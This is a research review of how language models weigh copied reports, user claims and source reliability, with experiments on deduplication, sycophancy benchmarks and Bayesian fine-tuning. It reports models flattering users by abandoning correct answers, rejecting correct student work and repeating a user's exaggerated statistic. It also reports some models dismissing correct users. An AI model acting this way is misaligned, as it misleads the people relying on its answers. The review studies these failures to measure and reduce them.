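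The commercial models handled literal copies better than the open models, but they could also reason more before answering. Schuster and colleagues read probabilities before the model had written anything, as did Liu and colleagues in most of their tests. GPT-5.5 was set to medium reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a small reasoning budget that the researchers could not switch off. These experiments therefore don't show how much of the advantage came from a better model and how much from reasoning before answering.

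More capable models seem to make better use of information about origins. Llama 3.2 and phi4 ignored the note about reprints, Pro reacted to it too strongly, and the trial identifiers and instruction fixed GPT-5.5's errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did best, giving copies and paraphrases almost no extra weight in the exact test by Shao and colleagues.

This success depended on a prompt that named each report's source, linked each copy to its original and explained that a copy contains no new information. The result shows that these models can discount copies they are told about, but not that they would recognise copies on ordinary web pages. GPT-5.5 is weaker than either of them, but its failure is still a reason for caution, because it could work out which papers shared a trial but didn't use that information when it assessed the evidence.

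### Instructions and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to count repetition. Schuster and colleagues instructed models to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and ignore "simple repetition". This reduced the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original preference for the government's answer.

Drawing attention to sources can also weaken the effect of good evidence. *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with an exact Bayesian answer, using evidence that ranged from copies to model-written summaries. Shao and colleagues report that adding statements about sources to the prompt could reduce the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 log-odds. This reduction is small, since 0.12 log-odds would lower a credence of 0.80 to 0.78.

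Schuster and colleagues had more success with training. They used the original Gemma 3 4B as a teacher and trained a copy of it on prompts in which one table appeared twice. The copy learned to give the same answer probabilities the teacher gave when each table appeared once. A smaller part of the training kept the copy's answers close to the teacher's on prompts without repetition.

This training, together with a prompt about source credibility, reduced the effect of repeating a social media user's table from 33.2 points to 7.2. The training used only newspapers and named people, so the improvement carried over to source types it had not covered. But it also changed some preferences unrelated to repetition. For example, the model's preference for a government agency over an unattributed table fell from 29.6 points to 21.5.

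The researchers trained only this one small model, on multiple-choice questions about tidy tables, and say the method may not work in more realistic settings. A model trained to ignore repetition may also ignore real confirmation. After training, the effect of two users who each had a table was closer to the effect of two users who shared one. But the two tables were identical, so the test can't show whether the model would still give proper weight to a second source that had investigated separately.

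### Removing copies before the model reads them

Software can also group reports by origin and show the model only one report from each group. Metales and colleagues tested this with 15,084 real news articles, into which they inserted true and false claims. Their software grouped the articles using its checks for shared text and for new details, and the model saw only the earliest report in each group. Except in the case of collusion, each false claim had one original report and ten copies. The table shows the percentage of claims that the models accepted:

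| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, in articles reworded by phi4 | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, in reworded articles with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two colluding outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

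The result for reprints is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same software to find the reprinted articles. The results for reworded articles don't have this problem. The filter also reduced the spread of false claims to a small model that learned from the claims phi4 had accepted. That model picked up 16% of the reprinted lies about invented people, down from 82% without the filter.

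In an earlier simulated test that included both Gemini models, showing one report per group reduced the share of copied lies accepted by 10 percentage points for Flash and 16 for Pro. Flash benefited least of the four models because a single report was usually enough to convince it, even without the copies.

Filtering out the copies reduced Llama's acceptance of true claims by 10 points, because repetition had led it to accept true claims as well as false ones. The underlying problem is that Llama uses the number of reports as a substitute for evidence, though a developer could mistake the drop for a fault in the filter.

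A single missed copy can still make one source look like two, as it did with the two-source rule, but the misses tended to come from the same articles. Metales and colleagues had phi4 write ten rewrites of each of 20 articles, and the software missed 6% of the rewrites. If the misses had been independent, the software would have missed at least one rewrite for about nine of the articles, but this happened for only three. When phi4 added invented details, the software missed at least one rewrite for ten of the 20.

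Keeping only the earliest report can also discard useful information. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, support for a record's answer was 3 to 30 points higher when the record included all 160 words from a source than when it included only 40. They therefore recommend grouping records by origin, removing exact repeats, keeping the different passages within each group, and limiting each group's weight. This suits clinical trials, where a later paper on the same trial may contain important safety results.

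Passages have to be grouped by source correctly, and knowing the number of sources isn't enough. Suppose two sources wrote four passages, two saying that a product works and two saying that it doesn't. If each source wrote two matching passages, the sources disagree. If each wrote one passage of each kind, each has contradicted itself. Software that groups documents by their text will sometimes group them wrongly, because copies and independent reports can look identical, as in the example from Bara.

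The filter doesn't catch colluding outlets, which agree on a lie but write their own articles. There are no copies to remove, and phi4 accepted almost as many of their lies with the filter as without it. Metales and colleagues suggest looking for evidence beyond the text of the articles, such as who owns the outlets and when they published.

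## How should a system weigh what its user says, and how do models do it?

A chatbot's user is usually a better source than any document on their own symptoms, plans and tastes, but may know no more than a stranger about the causes of inflation. A system should therefore trust a user to different degrees on different subjects, as some methods do with websites. For example, it might trust a user at 0.98 on where they live and at 0.6 on tax law. Users are close to infallible about their own beliefs. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) includes questions in which a user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it, and the right answer is always yes, even if the belief is false.

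Users also do more than report facts, and each kind of message needs its own likelihood ratio:

| Kind of message | Example | What its likelihood ratio depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Write a leaflet warning that this drug causes headaches" | Whether people request such leaflets more often when the warning is true |
| Testimony | "I took this drug and had headaches" | The user's memory and honesty |
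| Opinion | "I think this drug causes headaches" | How well the user's views on drugs follow the facts |
| Relayed document | "My doctor's letter says this drug causes headaches" | The doctor's accuracy, and how faithfully the user passes on the letter |

An instruction tells the system what to do, and is usually very weak evidence about the drug. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes levels of authority that determine which of two conflicting instructions a model should follow. Authority is different from reliability, because a user can decide how long the leaflet should be but not whether the drug causes headaches. Documents that a user passes on don't inherit the user's authority. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the first version of OpenAI's rules told models to treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information.

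### One sentence, two updates

Suppose a user writes, "I took this drug for a month and had headaches," and the system's prior credence that this happened is 0.06. Few people invent such a history, so suppose also that someone with that history is 100 times as likely to write the sentence as someone without it. The system's credence should then rise to 0.86.

The same sentence is much weaker evidence that the drug causes headaches. Suppose 30% of people have headaches in any given month, and 36% of people taking the drug would have them if it causes headaches. Even if the system is certain that the user's story is true, one such case has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which raises a credence of 0.2 in that claim to 0.23.

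These figures depend on who is speaking and why. If the user's history would help them obtain a controlled drug, the ratio might fall from 100 to 5, which would lower the credence in that history to 0.24. A pharmacist who says the drug causes headaches may be drawing on many cases, so the system should update more on that opinion than on one patient's experience.

### Do insistence and confidence count?

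When a user repeats a claim, the system should multiply the claim's odds by the probability that the user would repeat it if it were true, divided by the probability that they would repeat it if it were false. If mistaken users insist as readily as correct ones, this factor is 1, so repetition should not change the odds. Suppose the system asks the user to check, and 90% of users who are right stand by their claim, compared with 60% of those who are wrong. If the user stands by the claim, its odds rise by a factor of 1.5. Further insistence adds almost nothing unless the user has new grounds, such as having just read the label on the packet.

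A user's confidence is evidence if they express it more often when they are right. If a user says "I'm certain" about half of their true claims and a tenth of their false ones, the phrase multiplies the odds that a claim is true by an extra factor of 5. If they say it about every claim, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

A user's growing confidence may also come from the system. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who tells a chatbot what they believe and gets back examples chosen to fit that belief. If the user treats the examples as independent evidence, they become more confident without learning anything about the world. If they then insist more strongly and the system updates on that, it counts its own earlier answer as evidence.

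The new reasons a user gives can also be bad. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability problems in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Average performance fell by 34% when the suggestion came with a plausible justification written by a model, compared with 11% and 7% for two other kinds of justification. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at the original problems but were highly vulnerable to these justifications.

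A challenge that gives no reasons can still be useful if it makes the model check its work. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. But some changes are corrections. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told four small open models, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 71.7%. With 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy did not improve.

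If a challenged model abandons a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, the challenge raises its accuracy when that accuracy was initially below *c*/(*c* + *k*). This threshold is 76% for Qwen3-4B with long replies. In this experiment, the user's doubt contains no information about the answer, so the gain comes from the model's second attempt at the question.

### Why agreement doesn't prove sycophancy

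*Sycophancy* here means moving further towards a user's view than its value as evidence warrants. Agreement alone doesn't show sycophancy, because the model may already have held the same view or the user may have given it good evidence. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly requires a cue from the user, a shift towards the user, and a loss of epistemic quality.

One way to rule out that a model already agreed with the user is to test it on both sides of a question. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed 90% of the time with a user who preferred books to movies. It usually disagreed with a user who preferred movies, so it seems to have had a stable preference. On cats versus dogs and six other topics, it mostly agreed with whichever side the user took.

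A model that agrees with whichever of two answers its user gives may still be weighing the user's word correctly. If it is undecided between the answers and thinks the user is right 80% of the time, its credence in the user's answer should rise to 0.8. To judge whether it defers too much, we need to compare the size of its update with the strength of the evidence.

A model can sometimes check a user's claim by solving the problem itself. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) presented models with correct student solutions to engineering problems, along with a question from the student asserting that the work was wrong. Three open-weight models rejected the correct work on 34.6% of the problems they had solved themselves. The rate ranged from 20.0% for MiniMax-M3 to 50.0% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

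### BASIL: comparing a model with its own probabilities

Many questions have no agreed answer to check a model against, so in *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) derive the correct update from probabilities the model itself states. They ask for its prior probability for an outcome, then for the probability of some evidence if the outcome occurred and if it didn't. They use Bayes' rule to calculate a posterior from these three numbers and compare it with the posterior the model states.

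Suppose the model assigns the outcome a prior of 0.4, and assigns the evidence a probability of 0.6 if the outcome occurs and 0.3 if it doesn't. Its posterior should be 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or 0.57. If it outputs 0.65, its error is 0.08. If its output then rises from 0.65 to 0.75 when the user says they believe the outcome will occur, its log-odds increase by 0.48 and its error grows to 0.18.

Atwell and colleagues used three tasks: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture. For the cultural task, the evidence was the country. For the other two, a GPT-5 model wrote it, and two annotators judged 77% of a sample of the conversation evidence and 92% of the moral evidence to be of high quality. The models gave their posteriors with no opinion in the prompt, with a named person's opinion, and with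 the user's opinion. The table shows the results when the researchers asked directly for a probability:

| Model | Shift for a named person (log-odds) | Extra shift for the user (log-odds) | Typical error, no opinion | Typical error, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.307 | 0.366 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.293 | 0.330 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.454 | 0.422 |
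| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.257 | 0.273 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.197 | 0.184 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.269 | 0.273 |

All six models shifted more in response to the user's opinion than to the named person's, which was the control for how much an opinion ordinarily counts. The difference was small for the two commercial models. GPT-4o mini's total shift of 0.40 would move a credence of 0.5 to 0.60, which is correct for a source that is right 60% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B treated the user as a source that is right 76% of the time but ignored the named person.

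The error figures are harder to interpret because the Bayesian posterior includes the evidence but not the user's opinion. This gives the opinion a likelihood ratio of 1, although Atwell and colleagues say a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence. A model that gave the user's opinion modest, sensible weight could therefore be counted as making an error.

They also report that the user's opinion raised the error of models that had updated too far and lowered it for models that had updated too little. The first result follows arithmetically, because the comparison includes only cases where the model moved further in the same direction. Overall, the error clearly rose only for the two Llama models when the researchers asked directly for a probability.

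A more basic limit is that the score, like Imran and colleagues' test of favourite authors, measures coherence and not accuracy. Suppose a model rates worthless evidence as favouring an outcome by 9 to 1. It scores perfectly if it then raises its probability for that outcome from 0.5 to 0.9, and badly if it sensibly stays at 0.5.

Atwell and colleagues tested three remedies:

- *Calibration* adjusts the model's priors to match known outcomes, then multiplies its posterior odds by the same factor as its prior odds. This reduced the error, whereas adjusting the priors alone increased it.
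- *BayesSFT* trains the model on its 200 most Bayesian answers from each task, and uses the same target whether or not the prompt includes an opinion.
- *BayesDPO* shows the model pairs of possible posteriors during training and rewards it for preferring the more Bayesian one.

The only model trained was Llama 3.2 1B. Its extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with BayesSFT and to 0.41 with BayesDPO, and both methods reduced its error. But BayesSFT also raised its shift for a named person from −0.04 to 0.66, so the model favoured the user less partly because it deferred more to other people.

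### Users against documents and experts

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four newer models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but followed experts, reference works and lookup tools much more often than either. The models also followed a source more when its stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

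Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answer made little difference, which counts against the idea that they agree mainly to please the user. They seem to treat the user's claim as information and give it too much weight.

A model can look less sycophantic because it rejects most suggestions, whatever their source. In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions, Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was too easily swayed by users, but it distinguished them from credible sources more clearly than Opus 5 did.

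Models can also give the same text less weight when it comes from a user. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models that had answered wrongly a note with evidence for the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers when the text was presented as a "reference note" and 53.9% when it began with "I think". For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53.7% and 40.0%. It is reasonable to give a user's version somewhat less weight, since a user may misremember a document, but the models could have judged much of the content themselves.

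*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts containing a user's claim and a document that supported different answers. Qwen3.5-9B adopted the document's answer 57.1% of the time when it had only the document. When the user also made a wrong claim, it adopted the document's answer 44.0% of the time and the user's 22.5%. But the documents contradicted answers the model had got right, and the benchmark counted the document's answer as correct, so a model that recognised a false document and kept the true answer was marked as stubborn.

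Users can also slip a claim into an instruction. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far 18 models' expressed beliefs followed the user's on 349 claims, using prompts screened to exclude new evidence. A score of 0 means no movement, and 100 means that the model's log-odds move as far as the user's. The last two columns convert the scores into the credence a model would express when the user sounds 90% sure, if it would otherwise express 0.5:

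| Model | Score in conversation | Score under instruction | Credence in conversation | Credence under instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

All 18 models scored higher under instruction. The researchers kept only instructions where accuracy clearly mattered, so a request for debating points would not count. In one case, a user asked for a sign with an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never changed its mind could also score close to zero.

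### When the user is right

Ignoring a correct user is as much a failure to weigh evidence as giving in to a mistaken one. Models are especially likely to ignore a correct user about events after their training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) gives the example of a model answering that George Foreman is still alive, although he died in March 2025.

Suppose a user who is right about local news 90% of the time says that their town has a new mayor. If the model, based on its training data, assigns a 95% probability to the old mayor still being in office, the user's report raises the probability of a change from 5% to only 32%. If the model allows for the time since its training and starts with a 20% probability of a change, the report raises it to 69%. The model needs to account for its training data being out of date before it can weigh the user's report correctly, and a quick search would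 be better still.

Age isn't the only cause. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that various frontier models rebut some clearly true facts. Attempts to reduce sycophancy can add to the problem. Buchan altered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's internal activity to make it less agreeable. This cut its agreement by 89% on topics where it had agreed with both sides, but also cut its agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%.

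Ma and colleagues found a worse trade-off when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking task. The model's rate of abandoning correct answers fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its rate of correcting wrong answers after reading a reference note fell by 53.7 points.

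## Does training or outside calculation bring systems closer to the correct update?

When Ma and colleagues trained a model to resist pressure, it also rejected many good corrections. Training a model towards the correct update should avoid this trade-off, because the correct update is sometimes large and sometimes zero. Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and use it to supply inputs, such as a likelihood for each document, to ordinary software that applies Bayes' rule.

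### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained three small open models to copy a program that updates exactly. The models had to learn a traveller's preferences from the flights the traveller chose. This task doesn't involve unreliable sources, but it also requires a model to infer something hidden from evidence that arrives piece by piece. The method has five steps:

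1. The researchers simulate travellers who care about departure time, duration, stops and price. Each preference has five possible values, from strongly preferring low to strongly preferring high. Leaving out the traveller who is indifferent to everything, this gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 travellers.
2. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the traveller chose.
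3. A program called the Bayesian Assistant starts by treating all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out those that would have led to a different choice. It recommends the flight that best suits the average of the rest.
4. The researchers generate ten conversations per traveller between the traveller and this program, 6,240 in all, and keep its wrong recommendations.
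5. They train the language model to predict the program's recommendations.

For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller went on to choose. The table shows how often each version was right after five rounds:

| Model and task | Original | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
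| Gemma 2 9B, flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B, hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B, shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, flights | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B, hotels | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, shopping | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, flights | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hotels | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, shopping | 43% | 66% | 69% |

On the flight task, random guessing gives 33% accuracy, and the Bayesian Assistant reached 81%. The original models hardly improved after the first round. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often rely on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option.

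The models learned more from a Bayesian program's guesses, many of them wrong, than from the right answers. This is probably because the right answer in an early round depends on preferences that the conversation hasn't yet revealed, so a model can match it only by luck. The Bayesian guess depends only on what the model has seen, so the model can learn a rule that produces it.

The models were trained only on the flight task. The hotel task has the same structure, but the shopping task uses descriptions of real products, for which an exact Bayesian program would be hard to write. The improvement therefore carried over to a fairly different problem, although training directly on shopping conversations worked even better.

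Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on choices made by 500 people. The original models did well from the start, because many people want similar things, but they didn't learn from further choices. The trained models did learn, and they outperformed the Bayesian Assistant they had copied. The Assistant calculates its updates exactly, but it treats each choice as perfectly reliable evidence, so one careless choice can permanently rule out a person's real preferences.

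### What "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow" means

A trained model that recommends the wrong flight may have the wrong beliefs about the traveller or choose badly given what it believes. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in the same models, mainly Gemma 2 9B. They estimated a model's beliefs about the traveller's preferences using probes, which are simple formulas fitted to the model's internal activity. They then put those estimates into the Bayesian Assistant's formula for choosing a flight.

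The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Assistant's choice 84% of the time by itself and 86% of the time when the formula was applied to its beliefs, so most of the remaining disagreement came from the beliefs rather than from how it used them. For the version trained on right answers, the formula raised agreement from 69% to 78%, so that version wasn't fully using its information about the traveller.

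To test whether the beliefs affected the choices, the researchers altered the models' internal activity to imitate a preference, such as a liking for cheap flights. They measured how often the recommendation correctly changed or correctly stayed the same, giving both cases equal weight. The version trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77%, while the other scored 52%, which is about chance.

The alteration worked only when it covered many words and several layers of the network, so the beliefs seem to be spread across them. This makes the 86% harder to interpret, because the probes may have missed part of what the model believed. If they did, its real beliefs were better than the formula's score suggests, and more of the gap comes from how the model uses them.

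### Training a model to discount copies

Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on a problem closer to weighing web pages. Each prompt included a prior, the sources' track records and a series of reports. It also stated whether each reporter had taken a new measurement or only read an earlier report.

The control versions learned from the correct probabilities for some of the prompts. The full method also compared related prompts. It penalised a model if its answer changed when somebody merely passed on a report, if a later new measurement moved the answer by the wrong amount, or if the order of the reports mattered. The table gives average shifts and typical errors in log-odds:

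| Test | Qwen3-4B, control | Qwen3-4B, full method | Phi-4-mini, control | Phi-4-mini, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift after eight reports that only pass on earlier ones | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Error in response to new evidence, all unfamiliar conditions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| The same, longer chains of copies only | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| The same, unfamiliar priors and track records only | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 0.90 |

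A shift of 1.01 could take a credence from 0.5 to 0.73, though the correct shift is zero. Each of the eight reports quoted the model's previous answer, so the control versions' earlier answers partly influenced their later ones.

Huang and colleagues compared reports with the same author and result, where one was a copy and the other a new measurement. The fully trained versions showed 78% and 77% of the correct difference between the two, compared with 3% and 7% for the control versions, so training had not simply taught the models to ignore every report.

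The last row of the table shows that the models learned how to handle copies much better than they learned the arithmetic of reliability. Every source in the training prompts had been right more often than wrong, but four of the twelve track records in the harder test belonged to sources that had usually been wrong. A model should lower its credence in whatever such a source affirms, which the training had never required. With these unfamiliar numbers, the models' overall probabilities were also slightly less accurate after the full method than after the control training.

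Without any training, a short program extracted the numbers and stated origins from all 16,800 prompts in the main tests and calculated every answer correctly. Training a model for this task is therefore worthwhile only when the text is too messy for such a program to parse.

### Having the model supply the inputs

A language model can read untidy text and leave the calculation to software. Qiu and colleagues tested this on the flight task by asking models to rate the traveller's preferences, then using the Bayesian Assistant's formula to turn the ratings into a recommendation:

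| Model | Model recommends a flight | Formula uses the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Bayesian guesses | 76% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 38% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on Bayesian guesses | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 37% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on Bayesian guesses | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 57% |

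The formula helped four of the five untrained models but none of the trained ones, and training helped far more than the formula did. Training made Qwen much better at choosing flights without improving its ratings, so a model's stated beliefs may not reflect what it has learned. Qiu and colleagues didn't test models that reason at length before answering, so training may have a smaller advantage for those models.

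*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in the same way to forecast from retrieved documents. The model sets a prior in one call, without seeing any evidence, unless historical data can provide the prior. It then reads each document in a separate call and describes how strongly that document supports each possible answer. Software converts the descriptions into likelihoods, keeps one document from each group with a common source, and applies Bayes' rule. The comparison system gives the same model the same documents in one prompt and asks for a forecast.

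The table includes the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecast probabilities, for which lower is better:

| Model | Accuracy, one prompt | Accuracy, LEAP | Brier score, one prompt | Brier score, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4% | 64.1% | 0.231 | 0.237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.7% | 65.4% | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.3% | 61.0% | 0.264 | 0.252 |
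| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.7% | 68.7% | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 63.1% | 71.3% | 0.297 | 0.192 |

Accuracy improved modestly for most of the models. The clearer benefit was less overconfidence. On a smaller set of questions, the average gap between the system's confidence and its success rate fell from 0.184 to 0.088.

Part of the improvement comes from LEAP's prior. On a combined forecasting score, the single prompt got 0.651 on its own and 0.674 when it also received that prior. A version of LEAP that used slightly less text than the prompt with the prior got 0.714. Without its prior, LEAP got 0.643, slightly worse than the single prompt on its own.

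LEAP can also query the model about the same document several times and give that document less weight if the answers disagree. Chen and colleagues call this reliability sampling, but it measures how consistent the model's answers are, so a false document that is easy to understand would pass.

### Where the reliabilities come from

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, shows how much depends on knowing which sources are reliable. Singh built a memory for AI agents that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as a person's employer, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. A simulation without a language model then compared this with simpler ways of deciding which value is currently true:

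| Reliabilities given to the Bayesian memory | Bayesian update | Keep the latest value | Keep the most frequent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every claim | 67.1 | 73.5 | not reported |
| The true reliability of each claim's source | 100 | 74.3 | 48.2 |

Suppose a source that is right 90% of the time says that Ann works in Leeds, and two sources that are each right 60% of the time then say York. If these are the only two possibilities and they start out equally likely, the odds in favour of Leeds are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, a credence of 0.8. A system that assumes all three sources are right 75% of the time gets odds of 3/(3 × 3) = 1/3, a credence of 0.25. The system's arithmetic is correct, but its answer is wrong because its reliability estimates are wrong.

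The perfect score overstates what an accurate memory could achieve in practice. Even someone who knows every source's exact reliability will sometimes believe a reliable source when it is wrong. A score of 100 means the reliabilities in the simulation always pointed to the right answer.

A real system would have to estimate how reliable each claim is. In a second test, a language model did this from the claim's wording, giving confident statements an average of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. In four kinds of scenario, confident speakers were usually right, and the Bayesian memory scored 100, compared with 67 for keeping the latest value and 90 for a language model that read all the statements. In a fifth kind, the true claims were hedged and the false ones confident, and the Bayesian memory scored 0, compared with 42 for keeping the latest value and 17 for the language model. Singh built the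 link between confidence and truth into the first four kinds, so the test shows that the memory can use such a signal. It doesn't measure how often real conversations provide one.

Because any source can write confidently, Singh also tested limiting each claim's reliability according to the channel it came through. With a limit of 0.2, even 50 repetitions of a false claim failed to displace a true one backed by four trusted reports. If there are only two possible values, the memory treats a channel with a reliability of 0.2 as usually wrong, so each repetition counts against the claim.

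This protection lowers accuracy when the channel's reports are true. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a limit of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. A memory that treated low-trust reports as noise, as the Bovens–Hartmann model does, would ignore such corrections without counting them as evidence for the opposite. The test also supplied the right limit for each channel, but in practice somebody would have to work it out.

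Retrieval systems can instead estimate reliability by comparing sources across many questions, as Hwang and colleagues' system does. This uses evidence about accuracy and not just tone, but copying between sources can still distort the estimates. For example, one site might always be right while three others share text that is right 60% of the time. The three would always form the majority, so the system's formula would give each of them a weight of 3 and the accurate site 1.4. More questions wouldn't correct this, but removing copies first or checking some of the answers could.

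An accurate memory also makes little difference when sources rarely conflict. On 385 questions about long conversations, Singh's Bayesian update scored 70%, while keeping the latest value scored 72%. Most facts in those conversations came up only once or changed in a straightforward way.

### What a separate calculation can get wrong

The probabilities a model supplies can be less accurate than its overall judgement. In *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues compared several ways of having language models incorporate evidence. Some produced nearly exact Bayesian updates, but less principled updates often led to better results on the task. They conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately. If so, an exact calculation carries their errors into the answer, while a rough judgement may happen to compensate for them.

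A formula can also leave out part of the evidence. In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026) argues that a model should read each source separately and report its conclusion, a reliability category, its reasons and where the source came from. A fixed rule then combines these reports. Many such systems add up the sources that support a conclusion and accept it once the total passes a threshold. As the system consults more sources, weaker evidence is enough to pass the same threshold, an error Wu calls *count-scale drift*.

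Suppose a conclusion has a prior of 0.2, and each source supports it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Two supporting sources get the same total whether the system consulted three sources or six:

| Sources consulted | Sources in support | Vote total | Correct credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.001 |

Each source that could have supported the conclusion but didn't multiplies the conclusion's odds by 0.1/0.8 = 1/8, and the vote leaves this out. The error is larger for better readers, because their silence is stronger evidence. There is no error when silence carries no information, as when a page is about another subject. Adding log-likelihood ratios for silence as well as support would fix the error. Wu derived this method but did not deploy it, and the system Wu measured still uses weighted votes with hand-chosen weights and a hand-chosen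 threshold.

A system can calculate a precise probability from rough inputs. LEAP turns descriptions such as "strong support" into numbers, and Chen and colleagues tested how much those numbers matter by halving and doubling the strength of all the evidence. The Brier score changed little, from 0.206 to 0.217 and 0.214. But single forecasts can change a lot even when the average score doesn't. For example, three documents that each favour an answer by 3 to 1 raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.96. Halving the strength of the evidence on the log scale gives 0.84 instead, and doubling it gives 0.999. A system with no evidence favouring one of these settings should report the whole range.

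The calculation also assumes that the software has found any links between documents. When LEAP stopped grouping documents by source, the gap between its confidence and its success rate grew from 0.088 to 0.158. The model labels each document's source, so the software will count a disguised copy as new evidence.

Reading documents separately makes some of them harder to understand. If one page says that a ferry service has ended and another says "our earlier story was about last year", a model that sees only the second page may not know what that page corrects. Wu's readers therefore get a summary of the earlier sources. This restores some context, but one misreading can then influence the next, so the readings are no longer independent. Information can also be lost when a model turns text into structured facts. In a small test with 30 facts about a software project, this step reduced the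 share of questions Singh's memory system could answer from 100% to 97%.

Wu recommends reading each source separately when the number and quality of sources vary widely, when users need to know where a conclusion came from, and when no answer is better than a wrong one. For a few similar sources, Wu prefers a single prompt. The strongest models need a calculator less, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol already made almost exactly the correct update when Shao and colleagues gave them the numbers. A separate calculation still lets a user remove one document and see exactly how the credence changes.
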